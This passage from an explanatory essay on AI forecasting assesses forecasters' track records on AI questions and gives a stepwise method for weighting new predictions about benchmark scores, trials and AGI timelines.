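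The AI record fits the view that accuracy carries over only to similar questions. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on world politics, and that experience didn't help them on the Olympiad. The XPT's experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology. Ajeya Cotra came third of 421 in the AI Digest survey but greatly underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue.

Accuracy on next year's questions is even weaker evidence about the distant future. Before the XPT, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that feedback on long-range questions is slow and that good short-range substitutes are hard to find. The tournament then found no link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Bright Line Watch kept to this limit in July 2026, when it corrected the experts' forecasts of whether certain threats would occur but not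 their forecasts of what would follow if they did. It suspected the same pessimism in the second group but had no past forecasts of that type to measure it.

### How to read a new prediction

Suppose a panel of people who follow AI closely predicts that the best score on a new test will rise from 20% to 50% within a year.

The first step in weighting a new forecast is to restate it as a test that could fail, specifying the benchmark version, the date, and how many attempts and how much computing the model may use. The second is to check that it hasn't already come true. In 2026, Metaculus forecasters were still giving a 7% chance that a senior American military leader would join an election campaign, months after a recently retired vice admiral had filed to run for Congress. Two AI forecasting systems detected the filing and gave 99% and 100%.

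The next step is to find the trend. If the best score rose from 8% to 20% over the past year, its odds grew from 0.087 to 0.25, or 2.9 times. Another year at that pace would give odds of 0.72, or a score of 42%. The panel therefore expects progress to speed up slightly, and a reader should look for the panel's reason, such as a new training method. Where progress has recently accelerated, as it has on METR's time horizon measure, the latest pace is a better guide than the average pace over many years.

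The next step is to look up how the same people, or people like them, have done on similar questions, using a complete list if there is one. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), for example, still shows resolved and annulled questions. Readers can either count only questions whose deadline has passed or compare the early successes with the number the forecasts implied. Several misses with one cause count as one miss. With fewer than about ten separate questions, the record of the kind of source is probably a better guide than the individual's record.

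The last step is to adjust the new forecast by an amount fixed in advance. In the ten benchmark forecasts, the actual odds were typically about 1.5 times the forecast odds (mean 1.6, median 1.4). Applying this factor raises the panel's 50% to 60%. The factor varied so much that one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 43% to 75%, and this range deserves more attention than the 60%.

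Other kinds of prediction need different adjustments, and there is less evidence for them. For a forecast of how much AI will help people in a controlled trial, halving the predicted benefit is a sensible guess, though the actual result was worse than that in both trials described earlier. For a striking claim on X that AI will replace an occupation within a year, a fair starting point is Taylor's list, in which only one of the twelve predictions for 2025 was fully correct, because readers come across such claims much as Taylor did.

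There is no correction to apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, and that the wording of a question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. It recommends deciding in advance which observable events should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own. A reader can do the same with any long-range forecast by asking the forecaster what should happen within the next year if the forecast is right.
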